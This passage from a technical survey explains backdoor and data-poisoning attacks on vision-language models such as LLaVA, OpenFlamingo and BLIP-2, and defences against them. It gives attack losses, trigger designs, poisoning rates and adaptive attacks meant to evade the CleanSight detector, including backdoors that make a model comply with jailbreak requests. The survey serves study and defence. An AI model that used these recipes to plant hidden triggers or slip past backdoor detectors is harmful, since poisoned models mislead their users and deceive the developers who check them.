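Light training may not remove the backdoor, even in the newer models that train the encoder. After Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three epochs, the average ASR was still 94.2%.

An attacker can even make fine-tuning switch the backdoor on. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, do this for encoders that the victim will turn into classifiers. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on data like the victim's, and optimises a trigger that works on these copies but not on the original. They then train the encoder on the task and the backdoor together, with cross-entropy loss. Finally, they hide the backdoor by training on triggered images with the penalty

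max( 0, 2 + z_t − largest other score ),

where z_t is the score of the target class. The penalty disappears once some other class beats the target by 2.

With a ResNet-50 classifying satellite photographs into 45 classes, the ASR was 99.5% after poisoning, 0.01% after hiding and 87.1% after the victim's clean fine-tuning. DECREE flagged none of the five hidden encoders or five fine-tuned models. The 0.01% is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because the hidden model's accuracy on the same task was only 2.1%, about chance. A model that can't yet recognise a car park in a clean photograph may also fail to predict one when the trigger is present.

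The attack depends on guessing the victim's task. Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers and measured a stricter ASR, which counts only predictions that the trigger changes to the target. It was 45.2% on house numbers, but 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead. One defence, the trigger-inversion method CLIP-Inspector for prompt-tuned CLIP, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the ASR to 2.2%, but it doesn't apply to the other architectures.

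The experiments covered only classifiers. LLaVA-1.5 keeps its encoder frozen, so the encoder would never receive the training that activates the backdoor. If the encoder were instead trained on next-token loss, the attacker would have to anticipate a much more varied task than classifying satellite photographs.

### What a check of the data or the language model misses

A developer who builds LLaVA on BadVision's encoder can read every instruction example and find nothing wrong, because the images carry no trigger and the responses are true. Filtering the data by training loss won't help either, since there are no poisoned samples.

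Text-only tests of the language model would not reveal the backdoor either, because they never run the encoder. The language model's weights contain no backdoor. Liu and Zhang showed this by moving their backdoored encoder, without further backdoor training, to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which has a different language model. The ASR was again 100%, so replacing a suspect language model would leave the attack in place.

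The defender has to examine the encoder. LLaVA-1.5's training recipe never changes the CLIP encoder, so the weights in a finished model should match OpenAI's original file exactly, and a simple comparison of cryptographic hashes would expose any altered copy. This check doesn't work if the original publisher is the attacker or if the developer has trained the encoder further.

In those cases, the defender can check whether the encoder's output matches the picture. DEFUSE, which redraws an image from a single embedding, found 93.4% of BadEncoder's triggered images, and 84.3% of the images it flagged were triggered. Chen and colleagues did not test it on BadVision. A bus redrawn as a cat should be easy to spot, but BadVision's attacker could try to alter the patch features that LLaVA takes as input without changing the embedding that DEFUSE uses.

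## Poisoning the instruction data of LLaVA-type models

To poison the instruction data, an attacker puts a trigger in the image, the instruction or both in some of the training examples, and writes the response they want. The victim then trains the model as usual with the next-token loss. This lets the attacker choose the model's words without altering its encoder, whereas BadVision's attacker can choose only the scene that LLaVA describes and has to get the victim to use an altered encoder.

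### A five-token target

Suppose the attacker wants LLaVA to answer "bad model with backdoor injection" whenever an image contains a small patch, and has poisoned 1% of the training examples. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The table shows the probability of each token on a poisoned example, with its loss in brackets. All the probabilities are invented except the 1% in the third column.

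| Token | Before training | Phrase learned, trigger not | Backdoor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.01% (9.21) | 1% (4.61) | 98% (0.02) |
| model | 1% (4.61) | 95% (0.05) | 99% (0.01) |
| with | 10% (2.30) | 98% (0.02) | 99% (0.01) |
| backdoor | 0.1% (6.91) | 95% (0.05) | 99% (0.01) |
| injection | 5% (3.00) | 98% (0.02) | 99% (0.01) |
| Summed loss | 26.0 | 4.75 | 0.06 |

At the start of training, all five tokens are unlikely, and the first accounts for about a third of the loss. The other four are easy to learn because the model sees the correct preceding words. No clean response contains "bad model with", so the model can learn to predict "backdoor" next without using the image.

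The model has to choose between the attacker's sentence and an honest answer only at the first token, which it predicts from the image and the instruction alone. If it can't detect the patch, the best it can do is give "bad" a probability of 1% on every image, which is the share of examples that start with that word. The first token now accounts for 97% of the remaining loss.

Training can get stuck here. By the same gradient rule as for a classifier, each poisoned image raises the score of "bad" with a strength of 0.99, and each clean image lowers it with a strength of 0.01. There are 99 clean images for every poisoned one, so the two effects cancel. The summed loss has fallen by more than four-fifths, but a model that always writes the most likely token would never begin the attacker's sentence. Training makes further progress only if the model finds a feature that separates the triggered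 images from the clean ones.

If the attacker wants the phrase at the end of a normal answer, the difficult token comes later, at the point where the model would otherwise stop.

### VL-Trojan and the frozen encoder

A frozen image encoder makes that feature hard to find. Liang and colleagues studied the problem on OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of the vision-language model Flamingo. OpenFlamingo freezes its CLIP image encoder and its language model, and trains only the layers that connect them. The frozen encoder produces almost the same features for a photograph with an ordinary patch as for one without it, so the poisoned and clean examples pair different words with nearly the same input.

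VL-Trojan's solution is to compute a patch that the frozen encoder already responds to strongly. Let u(x) be the embedding of image x, x′ the same image with the patch, and v(y) the text embedding of the honest response y. The attacker looks for the patch that minimises λ_1 · L_separate + λ_2 · L_cluster, where

- L_separate = average of cos( u(x′), u(x) ) + cos( u(x′), v(y) )
- L_cluster = − average of cos( u(x_i′), u(x_j′) ) over pairs of triggered images.

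The first term moves a triggered image away from its original position and from text that describes it. The second gathers the triggered images so that the connecting layers have a single region to learn. The attack only has to make triggered images recognisable, because the poisoned responses supply the target, whereas BadCLIP and BadEncoder move images towards a target.

Liang and colleagues tested the two terms at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, with poisoned responses stating that the image shows a banana. An ordinary patch had an ASR of 0.7% on COCO photographs. A patch computed with the clustering term alone reached 16.6%, one with the separating term alone 89.0%, and one with both 96.7%. Separation clearly matters more, as the balance of gradients would suggest, because a tight group of triggered images is of little use if it lies among the clean ones.

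The attacker in these tests needs a copy of the victim's image encoder but has no control over the training. The copy is easy to get when the model uses a public CLIP encoder. Liang and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know which encoder the victim uses, by computing patches on three other CLIP encoders. The ASR dropped to 1.1%, 0.7% and 64.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

To cover this case, they add a second trigger to the instruction. They build a short string one character at a time, keeping the versions that change the instruction's embedding most. With both the string and the patch, the ASR was at least 97.7% for all three encoders. For two of them, the patch has almost no effect alone, so the string must account for nearly all of the attack's success.

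The headline result, an ASR of 99.8% with 116 poisoned examples, also uses both the image and text triggers. The best ordinary image trigger in the same test reached 37.3%. This comparison isn't misleading, because VL-Trojan's image patch reached 99.9% without a text trigger when the right encoder was used.

Freezing the encoder seems to raise the amount of poison an ordinary patch needs, but the patch can still work. *BackdoorVLM* reports that, on LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen encoder, a random-noise patch meant to force a refusal had an ASR of 0.0% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 99.0% at 5%. The encoder must preserve some trace of the patch, which the later parts of the model learn to use when there are enough poisoned examples.

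### Keeping the rest of the answer true

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) inserts the attacker's phrase into a caption that otherwise describes the picture correctly. This makes the attack harder to detect than one that answers every triggered image with the same sentence. The main target is BLIP-2, which joins a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through an adaptor. The attacker has the training data and controls the training, but changes only the adaptor. The trigger is a 20 × 20 pixel patch.

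The next-token loss suits this goal less well than it suits producing the fixed sentence in the example, because the model can't predict the random position where the attacker inserts the phrase. A ten-word caption has eleven possible positions, so if all are equally likely, the loss on a poisoned example can't fall below log 11, or about 2.4, however well the model has learned the trigger. The poisoned captions also teach the model unnatural word sequences. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained on this loss alone sometimes repeated the phrase or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

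They therefore add a loss that compares the embeddings of words. If e_i is the embedding of the correct token at position i and ē_i the embedding that the model predicts, the extra term is

L_SP = − average of cos( ē_i, e_i ),

which they call the semantic preservation loss. It applies to clean and poisoned examples alike. The next-token loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it gives no credit for a near miss. Under the embedding loss, "puppy" in place of "dog" should cost less than "spoon", because its embedding is closer.

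L_SP improves the captions slightly. With a whole sentence as the target, TrojVLM had an ASR of 97.9% on Flickr8k. After the inserted sentence was removed, the captions of triggered images had a CIDEr score of 114.3, about the same as the 113.5 of a clean model on clean images. Without L_SP, the score was 108.4 and the ASR was unchanged. L_SP added 3.6 points when the target was a single word and 2.3 points when it was a web address. The plain next-token loss thus accounts for most of the attack's success at keeping the caption accurate.

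One of their tests shows that the backdoor is local. They set all the image features to zero except the 1% covering the trigger, and the model still wrote the attacker's sentence, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt. When they removed that 1% too, the model wrote only the generic description.

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents **VLOOD**, an attack for someone who has a trained model but not its training data. Of the two attacks that Lyu later included in a dissertation, only VLOOD works without the original data. The attacker takes 3,000 image-text pairs from another public dataset, makes a triggered copy of each, and fine-tunes the model on all 6,000 pairs.

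Half of the examples now contain the attacker's phrase, which creates a new problem. A model that can't yet detect the trigger will start the phrase about half the time, on clean images too. VLOOD's loss has two extra terms to counter this and to keep the captions accurate:

L = (1 − λ) · ( L_clean + L_CKP ) + λ · ( L_poison + L_CCP ).

L_clean and L_poison are the ordinary next-token losses on clean and poisoned examples. L_CKP measures how far the model's word probabilities on clean inputs differ from the original model's. L_CCP penalises the distance between predicted and correct word embeddings on poisoned inputs, much like TrojVLM's extra loss. The attacker adjusts the weight λ during training, raising it when the model does better on clean examples and lowering it when the model does better on poisoned ones.

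The table shows what each part does on Flickr8k. The target is the five-word phrase from the example above.

| Training loss | ASR without trigger | ASR with trigger | CIDEr without trigger | CIDEr with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next-token loss only | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 | 111.4 |
| with L_CKP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 | 111.6 |
| with L_CCP | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| with adjusted λ | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 | 109.7 |
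| all three (VLOOD) | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 | 110.7 |

With the next-token loss alone, the phrase appears in the captions of most images without the trigger, so any user would notice it. L_CKP stops this but also removes the backdoor. Adjusting λ keeps the phrase out of captions for clean images and preserves the backdoor, but it makes the captions worse, which L_CKP seems to repair.

L_CCP, the term meant to keep triggered captions faithful, shows no benefit in these results. Triggered captions score 111.4 under the plain loss and 110.7 under VLOOD, and adding L_CCP alone lowers the score. One possible reason is that Lyu and colleagues pass the distance S through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−S), which is almost flat when S is large. At S = 10 its slope is about 0.00005, so the term would barely affect training. The table has no row for VLOOD's other two parts without L_CCP, so we can't isolate the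 term's contribution.

Working without the original data also lowers accuracy. On VQAv2 questions without the trigger, the clean BLIP-2 model scored 66.1 and TrojVLM scored between 65.5 and 66.7, but VLOOD scored 60.9.

### Five goals on the same model

Papers on these attacks use different models, triggers and amounts of poison, so it is hard to tell whether some goals are more difficult to achieve than others. *BackdoorVLM*, published in November 2025, compares five goals under the same conditions. It fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 clean examples plus about 200 or 1,000 poisoned ones (poisoning rates of roughly 1% and 5%). The image encoder stays frozen in the main tests, and the projector and the language model train for two epochs.

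The benchmark covers twelve attacks. Some put the trigger in the instruction, as a rare word or a harmless-looking sentence. Others put it in the image, as a patch of noise, a faint wave pattern or a blended cartoon. The rest combine the two. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA for three of these triggers.

| Goal | What counts as success | Rare word, 1% | Blended cartoon, 1% | Noise patch, 1% | Noise patch, 5% |
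|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | the answer is exactly a fixed refusal | 100.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Jailbreak | the answer opens by agreeing to a request the model should decline | 99.7% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 99.7% |
| Perceptual hijack | the answer describes the attacker's picture, the Mona Lisa | 98.4% | 93.8% | 0.6% | 65.4% |
| Malicious injection | a normal answer ends with a fixed phrase | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
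| Concept substitution | the answer says "banana" where it should say "car" | 73.0% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 71.7% |

The jailbreak and substitution figures for the noise patch at 1% aren't good evidence of a backdoor, because the same models scored 26.1% and 11.2% without the trigger. In the substitution attack, the poison had taught the model to call some cars bananas whether or not the patch was there.

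**Targeted refusal** is the easiest goal for the blended trigger and closely resembles the worked example. The response is the same for every image and question, so the trigger only has to determine how it begins, and the model then continues with the memorized text. The refusal is 18 words long and must match exactly, yet about 200 poisoned examples were enough to reach an ASR of 97.3%. This supports the argument that the later tokens of a fixed phrase add little difficulty.

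VL-Trojan's results seem to show the opposite, because its ASR tended to fall as the target grew from one word to six. But that test used only about 23 poisoned examples, and OpenFlamingo's language model was frozen and couldn't learn the phrase as text. Each longer target also used different words, so length was not the only thing that changed.

For the jailbreak goal, too, the model mostly has to learn how to begin its answer. The success criterion checks only the opening words, so a high ASR doesn't establish that the rest of the answer is complete or useful. The training data included refusals of the same requests without the trigger, which gave the model clear examples of both complying and refusing.

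In malicious injection, the model must write a normal answer of unpredictable length and then continue where it would usually stop. Continuing is also a single choice, but it comes after many tokens that depend on the image and not on the trigger. LLaVA learned injection almost as well as refusal, but Qwen did not. With the blended trigger, Qwen's ASR was 29.9% for injection and 64.3% for refusal.

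**Concept substitution** is harder for a different reason. The model has to detect the trigger and replace the word for a car wherever the answer would mention one, leaving the rest unchanged. That word's position varies between answers, and there is no fixed phrase to learn. The attacker also includes clean examples about cars to stop the substitution from spreading to images without a trigger, and these train the model to produce the same words that the poisoned examples train it to replace.

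The text trigger, a rare word, is easy for a language model to detect. It gave an ASR of at least 98% for the other four goals but only 73.0% for concept substitution, so the difficulty evidently lies in the goal rather than the trigger.

Perceptual hijack shows the opposite pattern. The rare word reached an ASR of 98.4% with about 200 poisoned examples, but the noise patch reached only 65.4% with 1,000. The difficulty seems to come from combining a visual trigger with a frozen encoder. In separate runs at 5%, training the encoder as well as everything else raised the patch's ASR from 59.5% to 98.4%. But keeping the encoder frozen and training the rest with LoRA, a method that learns small additions to the existing weights, gave 93.6%. The training settings therefore matter about as much as freezing the encoder.

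The five percentages are not directly comparable, since an exact match is a stricter test than a mention of one concept. Their order also depends on the model. On Qwen, the blended trigger worked best for perceptual hijack (72.2%) and worst for injection.

When the trigger has a text part and an image part, the model mostly learns the text. On LLaVA, a combined word and patch for the injection goal had an ASR of 99.2%, compared with 99.3% for the word alone and 0.0% for the patch alone. Both parts predict the attacker's response equally well in the training data, so once the model relies on the word, learning the patch doesn't lower the loss any further. To make both parts necessary, an attacker has to add examples that contain only one part and have normal responses. With such examples, VL-Trojan's text trigger alone forced a refusal only 9.3% of the time, compared with 98.8% for both parts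 together.

None of these attacks did much visible damage to LLaVA's ordinary performance. At a 1% poisoning rate, its accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 76.7% to about 75.2%. However, the baseline is the original model rather than one fine-tuned on the same 20,000 clean examples, so the drop may have nothing to do with the poison.

### Shadowcast: poison without a trigger

In every attack so far in this section, a careful reader could find the poisoned examples, because the response doesn't fit the picture or contains a strange phrase. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using images and texts that match. The attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because it uses no trigger at test time. The model misreads ordinary photographs of the attacker's chosen subject.

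In one of their tests, the attacker wants LLaVA to mistake a car's check engine light for a low fuel light. The attacker takes a photograph x_d of a low fuel light and has a model write a caption that clearly says so. Then the attacker alters the photograph slightly, so that the image encoder f gives it features close to those of a photograph x_o of a check engine light:

minimise ‖ f(x_p) − f(x_o) ‖, where no pixel of x_p differs from x_d by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

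The poisoned image x_p still looks like a low fuel light to a person, and its caption is correct. But the features LLaVA extracts from it are those of a check engine light, so training connects those features with the words "low fuel". A driver who later uploads an unaltered picture of a check engine light gets the wrong answer.

The frozen encoder, an obstacle for ordinary triggers, helps this attack because the features the attacker computed in advance are exactly the ones LLaVA receives during training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus the poison. With 30 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of new photographs. With 50, or 1.4% of the data, it succeeded on over 80% for the warning lights and over 95% when the goal was to make LLaVA identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

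The poisoned text can also argue for a claim instead of giving a name. In two further tests, the poisoned model described junk food as nutritious, or video games as good for children's physical health. A classifier attacked in the same way could only give the wrong label, whereas LLaVA explains its false claim in fluent sentences. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether an answer made the intended claim, and people agreed with its judgments 99% of the time. A model trained on clean data already made the video game claim for about half of the images, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

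The poison still worked, though less well, when Xu and colleagues computed it on a different vision-language model. It also survived JPEG compression in three of the four tests.

Because Shadowcast uses no trigger, every correctly captioned picture of a check engine light contradicts its poison, whereas clean examples don't contradict a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. *BackdoorVLM* reports a success rate of 0.0% for Shadowcast on both models when the goal was to make the models mistake cars for bananas. It attributes this to Shadowcast being designed for concepts of a similar kind, such as two people or two warning lights. The number of contradictions may also have contributed, since everyday photographs show many cars and probably few dashboard lights.

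### How many poisoned examples are enough?

The experiments on LLaVA and similar models used instruction sets of 3,500 to about 70,000 examples, while LLaVA-1.5's own set has 665,000. How many examples an attacker would need to poison in the larger set depends on whether the attack's success is determined by the fraction of poisoned examples or by their number. For instance, 1% of *BackdoorVLM*'s 20,000 examples is 200. Matching that fraction in LLaVA-1.5's set would take 6,650 poisoned examples, while matching the number would still take only 200.

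In text-only language models, a poisoning attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

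The attack worked about equally well on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack required more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch, possibly because it depends on a certain number of separate updates on the poison.

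They also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to LLaVA's case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary instruction data. Again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR. But for every poisoned example they added one harmful request that had no trigger and was refused, so only the amount of harmless data varied independently of the poison. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when examples that directly contradict the backdoor become more common relative to the poisoned ones.

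Part of this should carry over to LLaVA, because its instruction tuning trains the same kind of language model with the same next-token loss. A trigger phrase in the instruction is therefore a very similar attack. LLaVA could also inherit a backdoor from the text its language model was trained on, although Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. They did not test models that take images.

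The worked example suggests that the amount of clean data matters little if the model can distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, because then few clean examples counteract the poison. A rare phrase and a patch like VL-Trojan's both meet this condition, but an ordinary patch may not when the encoder is frozen. If the patch's features overlap with those of clean images, each additional clean example trains the model away from the attacker's first token, and the attacker may need more poison to compensate.

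VL-Trojan's experiments only weakly test whether attack success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Liang and colleagues added 116 poisoned examples to each of two instruction sets, making up 0.5% of one and 0.16% of the other. On COCO captions, VL-Trojan's ASR was almost 100% with both sets. In the larger set, the ordinary patch's ASR was lower (26.8%, compared with 37.3% in the smaller set), but a blended trigger's was higher (37.2%, compared with 30.7%). These differences can't be attributed to size alone, because one set taught the model to describe a picture and the other to spot the differences between two. *BackdoorVLM* doesn't answer the question either, because it kept the clean data at 20,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples changed together. A direct test would keep 200 poisoned examples and increase the clean ones from 20,000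 to LLaVA-1.5's full 665,000.

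## Repairing and guarding LLaVA-type models

Neural Cleanse and CLIP-Inspector run one search for each class. A LLaVA-type model has no list of classes, because the attacker's target may be any string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token responses. When the target is a fixed sentence, a defender could search for only its first token, since the trigger mostly has to determine how the answer begins. But that would still take 32,000 searches, and it would miss a phrase that the attacker inserts in the middle of a caption.

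*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* also notes that most existing defences suit models that handle only images or only text, and assume that the defender can adjust all the weights. Someone who tunes a LLaVA-type model often can't change the image encoder or the core of the language model, and doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target response.

Some classifier defences need no list of classes, so they can be applied to these models with few changes, but they work poorly. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, tested three of them on a captioning model with a BadNets backdoor and an ASR of 98.2%. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 71.3%, an entropy-based filter to 79.6%, and STRIP to 88.5%.

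### Replacing implausible responses during training

*BYORn* (2026), short for "Bootstrap Your Own Responses", is a method for fine-tuning on data that may be poisoned. It uses the pre-trained model to judge whether each response is plausible given its image and prompt, and replaces implausible responses with ones the model generates.

The phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" from the earlier worked example shows why this can work. Before training, the model gave the phrase a summed loss of 26.0, or a probability of about five in a trillion. Any long response has a low total probability, so a sensible score would average the loss over the tokens. The phrase's average loss is 5.2 per token, which is high for a sentence meant to answer a question about a picture.

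Replacing a poisoned response with an honest one should help more than deleting the example. Suppose the data contains 100 poisoned examples and the defender detects 90. If the defender deletes those, the only examples left with the trigger are the ten that pair it with the attacker's phrase. If the defender gives the 90 images honest responses, a model that recognises the trigger minimises its loss by starting the attacker's phrase only 10% of the time. It would then answer honestly if it always picked the most likely token.

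*BYORn* also shows theoretically that the gradient of its training objective matches that of an estimated upper bound on the model's expected loss on clean data. This supports the claim that the method preserves ordinary performance, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model also has a low loss on clean data.

The method depends on poisoned responses being implausible, and an attacker can try to avoid that. The two attacks that Lyu presents, TrojVLM and VLOOD, aim to keep the rest of the response coherent and true to the image. If ten ordinary tokens with an average loss of 2 surround the five-token phrase, the average over the whole response is only 3.1, though scoring each token separately would still expose the phrase.

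Poisoned responses are harder to identify as implausible when the attack has other goals. In concept substitution, only the substituted word is implausible. A jailbreak response may not be implausible, since even an unpoisoned model complies with some jailbreak requests. A clean-label attack would leave no implausible response to replace.

A model may detect Shadowcast's poison more easily than a person can. The altered image of a low fuel light has the features of a check engine light, so a pre-trained model that recognises check engine lights should rate the caption as implausible.

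*BYORn* reports that its method achieves a better trade-off between clean performance and ASR than earlier defences and withstands adaptive attacks. Unfamiliar tasks could still be a problem. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on X-rays, the pre-trained model may rate the correct diagnosis as implausible, and replacing that diagnosis with the model's own guess would defeat the purpose of the fine-tuning.

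### Training on two views of each image

Fang and colleagues don't try to identify the poisoned examples. They show the model every training image twice, once as it is and once with a random patch altered. The patch covers 1% to 5% of the picture, and the method masks it, fills it with noise or shuffles it. Let φ be the features from a middle layer, p the model's probabilities for the next token, and H(p) their entropy. A tilde marks the altered view. The loss is

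L = L_task + λ_1 · average of ‖ φ(x) − φ(x̃) ‖² + λ_2 · average of cos( p, p̃ ) + λ_3 · average of max( 0, H_0 − H(p) ).

L_task is the usual next-token loss. The second term makes the features of the two views agree, so that the model relies less on any small region. The third pushes the output probabilities for the two views apart. Fang and colleagues argue that a backdoored model gives a triggered image the same fixed response in both views, while its responses to ordinary images vary somewhat. They add the last term, which penalises overconfidence, to stop the third from damaging the model's ordinary answers.

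The third term is hard to justify, because a good model should also give nearly the same answer when something covers a small part of a picture. In training, the model predicts each token from the same correct preceding words in both views, so even an ordinary caption has little room to vary. The second and third terms also conflict, because identical features in the middle layer would lead to identical outputs.

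The ablation suggests that feature agreement accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Against a BadNets patch, the ASR fell from 98.1% to 65.6% with the feature term alone, to 53.7% with the output term added, and to 48.7% with all three terms. Fang and colleagues nevertheless call the output term the core of the method. They didn't test it alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

Across six attacks on OpenFlamingo at a poisoning rate of 5%, the defence reduced the ASR on COCO images from 96.7–98.9% to 27.1–58.6%. A blended trigger was the hardest to suppress, which makes sense because altering one small region leaves most of the trigger intact. Results on Otter and BLIP-2 were similar, but Fang and colleagues didn't test LLaVA. The defence roughly doubles training computation but adds none at test time. It also lowered the CIDEr score of a model trained without poison from 98.9 to 89.4. These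 are large drawbacks for a defence that still lets attacks succeed on a quarter to more than half of triggered images.

### CleanSight: checking attention at test time

A user who receives a finished model may have no training data to clean. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose CleanSight in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. It checks each input as it arrives, without changing the model's weights.

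One defense uses the language model's attention. When the model writes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens, including those from the image and the user's prompt. In a clean model's middle layers, image tokens usually receive much less attention than text. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this in a backdoored model, and that the extra attention falls on the image tokens covering the trigger. They call this "attention stealing".

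For each head, the method calculates

S = total attention on image tokens / total attention on prompt tokens.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on clean examples and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S for every head in a few middle layers (10 to 12 in LLaVA-1.5).
2. For a new input, collect the same ratios in a vector s and calculate the score ‖ (s − μ)/σ ‖.
3. Flag the input if its score is higher than that of 99% of the clean examples.
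4. In a flagged input, find every image token to which any head gives more attention than a threshold τ, and block attention to those tokens in all later layers and for the rest of the response.

Suppose a head normally puts 20% of its attention on the image and 40% on the prompt. The ratio of image to prompt attention is 0.5, and it might vary across clean examples with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the head puts 60% of its attention on a triggered image and 15% on the prompt, the ratio is 4, which is 14 standard deviations above the mean. Zhang and colleagues keep the heads separate because averaging them would dilute a change that affects only a few.

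In LLaVA-1.5, information from the image starts to influence the text at layer 10, according to earlier experiments that blocked attention one layer at a time. For other models, this layer has to be measured separately.

There is good evidence that the attention causes the attacker's response rather than merely accompanying it. When Zhang and colleagues made the attention on the image uniform, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger's pixels were intact. Distorting the pixels barely reduced the ASR on LLaVA, but it was an effective defense for a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data.

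In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the projector of LLaVA-1.5, on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. When they lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, or 30 examples, the defence reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% for BadNets, from 87.5% to 2.7% for a blended cartoon, and from 57.0% to 2.3% for ISSBA, which adds a different invisible trigger to each image. At 0.1%, none of the attacks created a backdoor. CleanSight also reduced the ASR of these three attacks from 100% to 0% on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, while lowering question-answering accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

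In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that CleanSight increased the average time per query by 50%, from 1.47 to 2.20 seconds. It stopped BadNets completely but left TrojVLM with an ASR of 11.7%. They suggest that this is because inserting a phrase into a normal caption, as TrojVLM does, disturbs attention less than replacing the whole answer. They were comparing CleanSight with their own method, but three of them had also developed CleanSight, so they had little reason to run it badly.

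### Attackers who know about CleanSight

In the supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the attacker's training loss in three ways. Each cell gives the ASR on LLaVA before and after the defence.

| What the penalty discourages | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a high ratio S | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% | 98.4% → 7.4% |
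| a high detection score | 88.4% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% | 52.7% → 4.2% |
| uneven attention across the image | 89.4% → 0% | 97.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The first two penalties were supposed to hide triggered images from the detector, but it still caught 92% to 100% of them. This shows that the penalties were too weak or badly designed, but it doesn't show that hiding is impossible. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to redirect attention to work, so an attacker can't hide the change without destroying the backdoor. The drop in ISSBA's ASR to 52.7% supports this, but they report only one result for each attack and penalty. Testing a range of penalty strengths would show whether the change in attention disappears before the backdoor does.

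They attribute the failure of the third penalty to traces of attention that remain on the trigger. The low pruning threshold τ, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.0001 by default, may be a simpler explanation. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so if a head spreads its attention evenly over them, every token exceeds the threshold once the image receives more than 5.8% of its attention. CleanSight would then block the entire image. This would stop the attack, but the model would have to finish its answer using only what earlier layers had already passed from the image to the text.

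False alarms could cause the same loss of detail in clean images. The 99% threshold implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but the rates measured in these tests ranged from 0% to 8%.

### OrthoPurify: comparing two weight updates

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, repairs the weights once, so it adds nothing to the time per query. It starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the model. If W is a weight matrix in the suspect projector and W_pre the same matrix in the public pre-trained version, the update is

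ΔW = W − W_pre.

The defender also needs an update from clean training for comparison, so they fine-tune the pre-trained projector on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This leaves the model far from fully trained, but the main directions of its update settle quickly. After two steps, the suspicious directions found using this model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

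OrthoPurify then applies singular value decomposition to each update matrix. This gives a set of directions in the matrix's input space, ordered by how strongly the matrix scales each one. It keeps the ten strongest directions from each update and compares the two sets by their principal angles.

If each update were a single direction in a plane, the principal angle would be the ordinary angle between two lines. For example, a clean update along (1, 0) and a suspect one along (0.17, 0.98) would be 80° apart.

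Now suppose each update has two directions in three-dimensional space. The clean update has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the suspect one has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.17, 0.98). Each pair defines a plane. The planes share their first direction, and their second directions are 80° apart, so the principal angles are 0° and 80°.

Comparing the directions one by one could miss this tilt, because different pairs of directions can describe the same plane. For example, (0.71, 0.12, 0.70) and (0.71, −0.12, −0.70) also describe the suspect plane, but each is only 44° from the clean plane, so both would pass a 50° limit. Principal angles avoid this problem because they are the same whichever pairs describe the planes. To calculate them, the defender makes a table of the dot products between the two sets of directions, finds its singular values (here 1 and 0.17) and takes the angles with those cosines.

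OrthoPurify flags every direction with a principal angle above 50°. If the columns of D are the flagged directions, the repaired matrix is

W_new = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

The repair undoes fine-tuning in the few flagged directions and keeps the rest. The repaired matrix gives the same output as the pre-trained matrix for an input along a flagged direction, and the same output as the suspect matrix for an input at right angles to every flagged direction.

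Yang and colleagues first looked at the five strongest directions in LLaVA's projector. For each of six attacks, most directions were within 30° of the clean update and one was more than 70° away. With ten directions and the 50° limit, the method removes three to seven.

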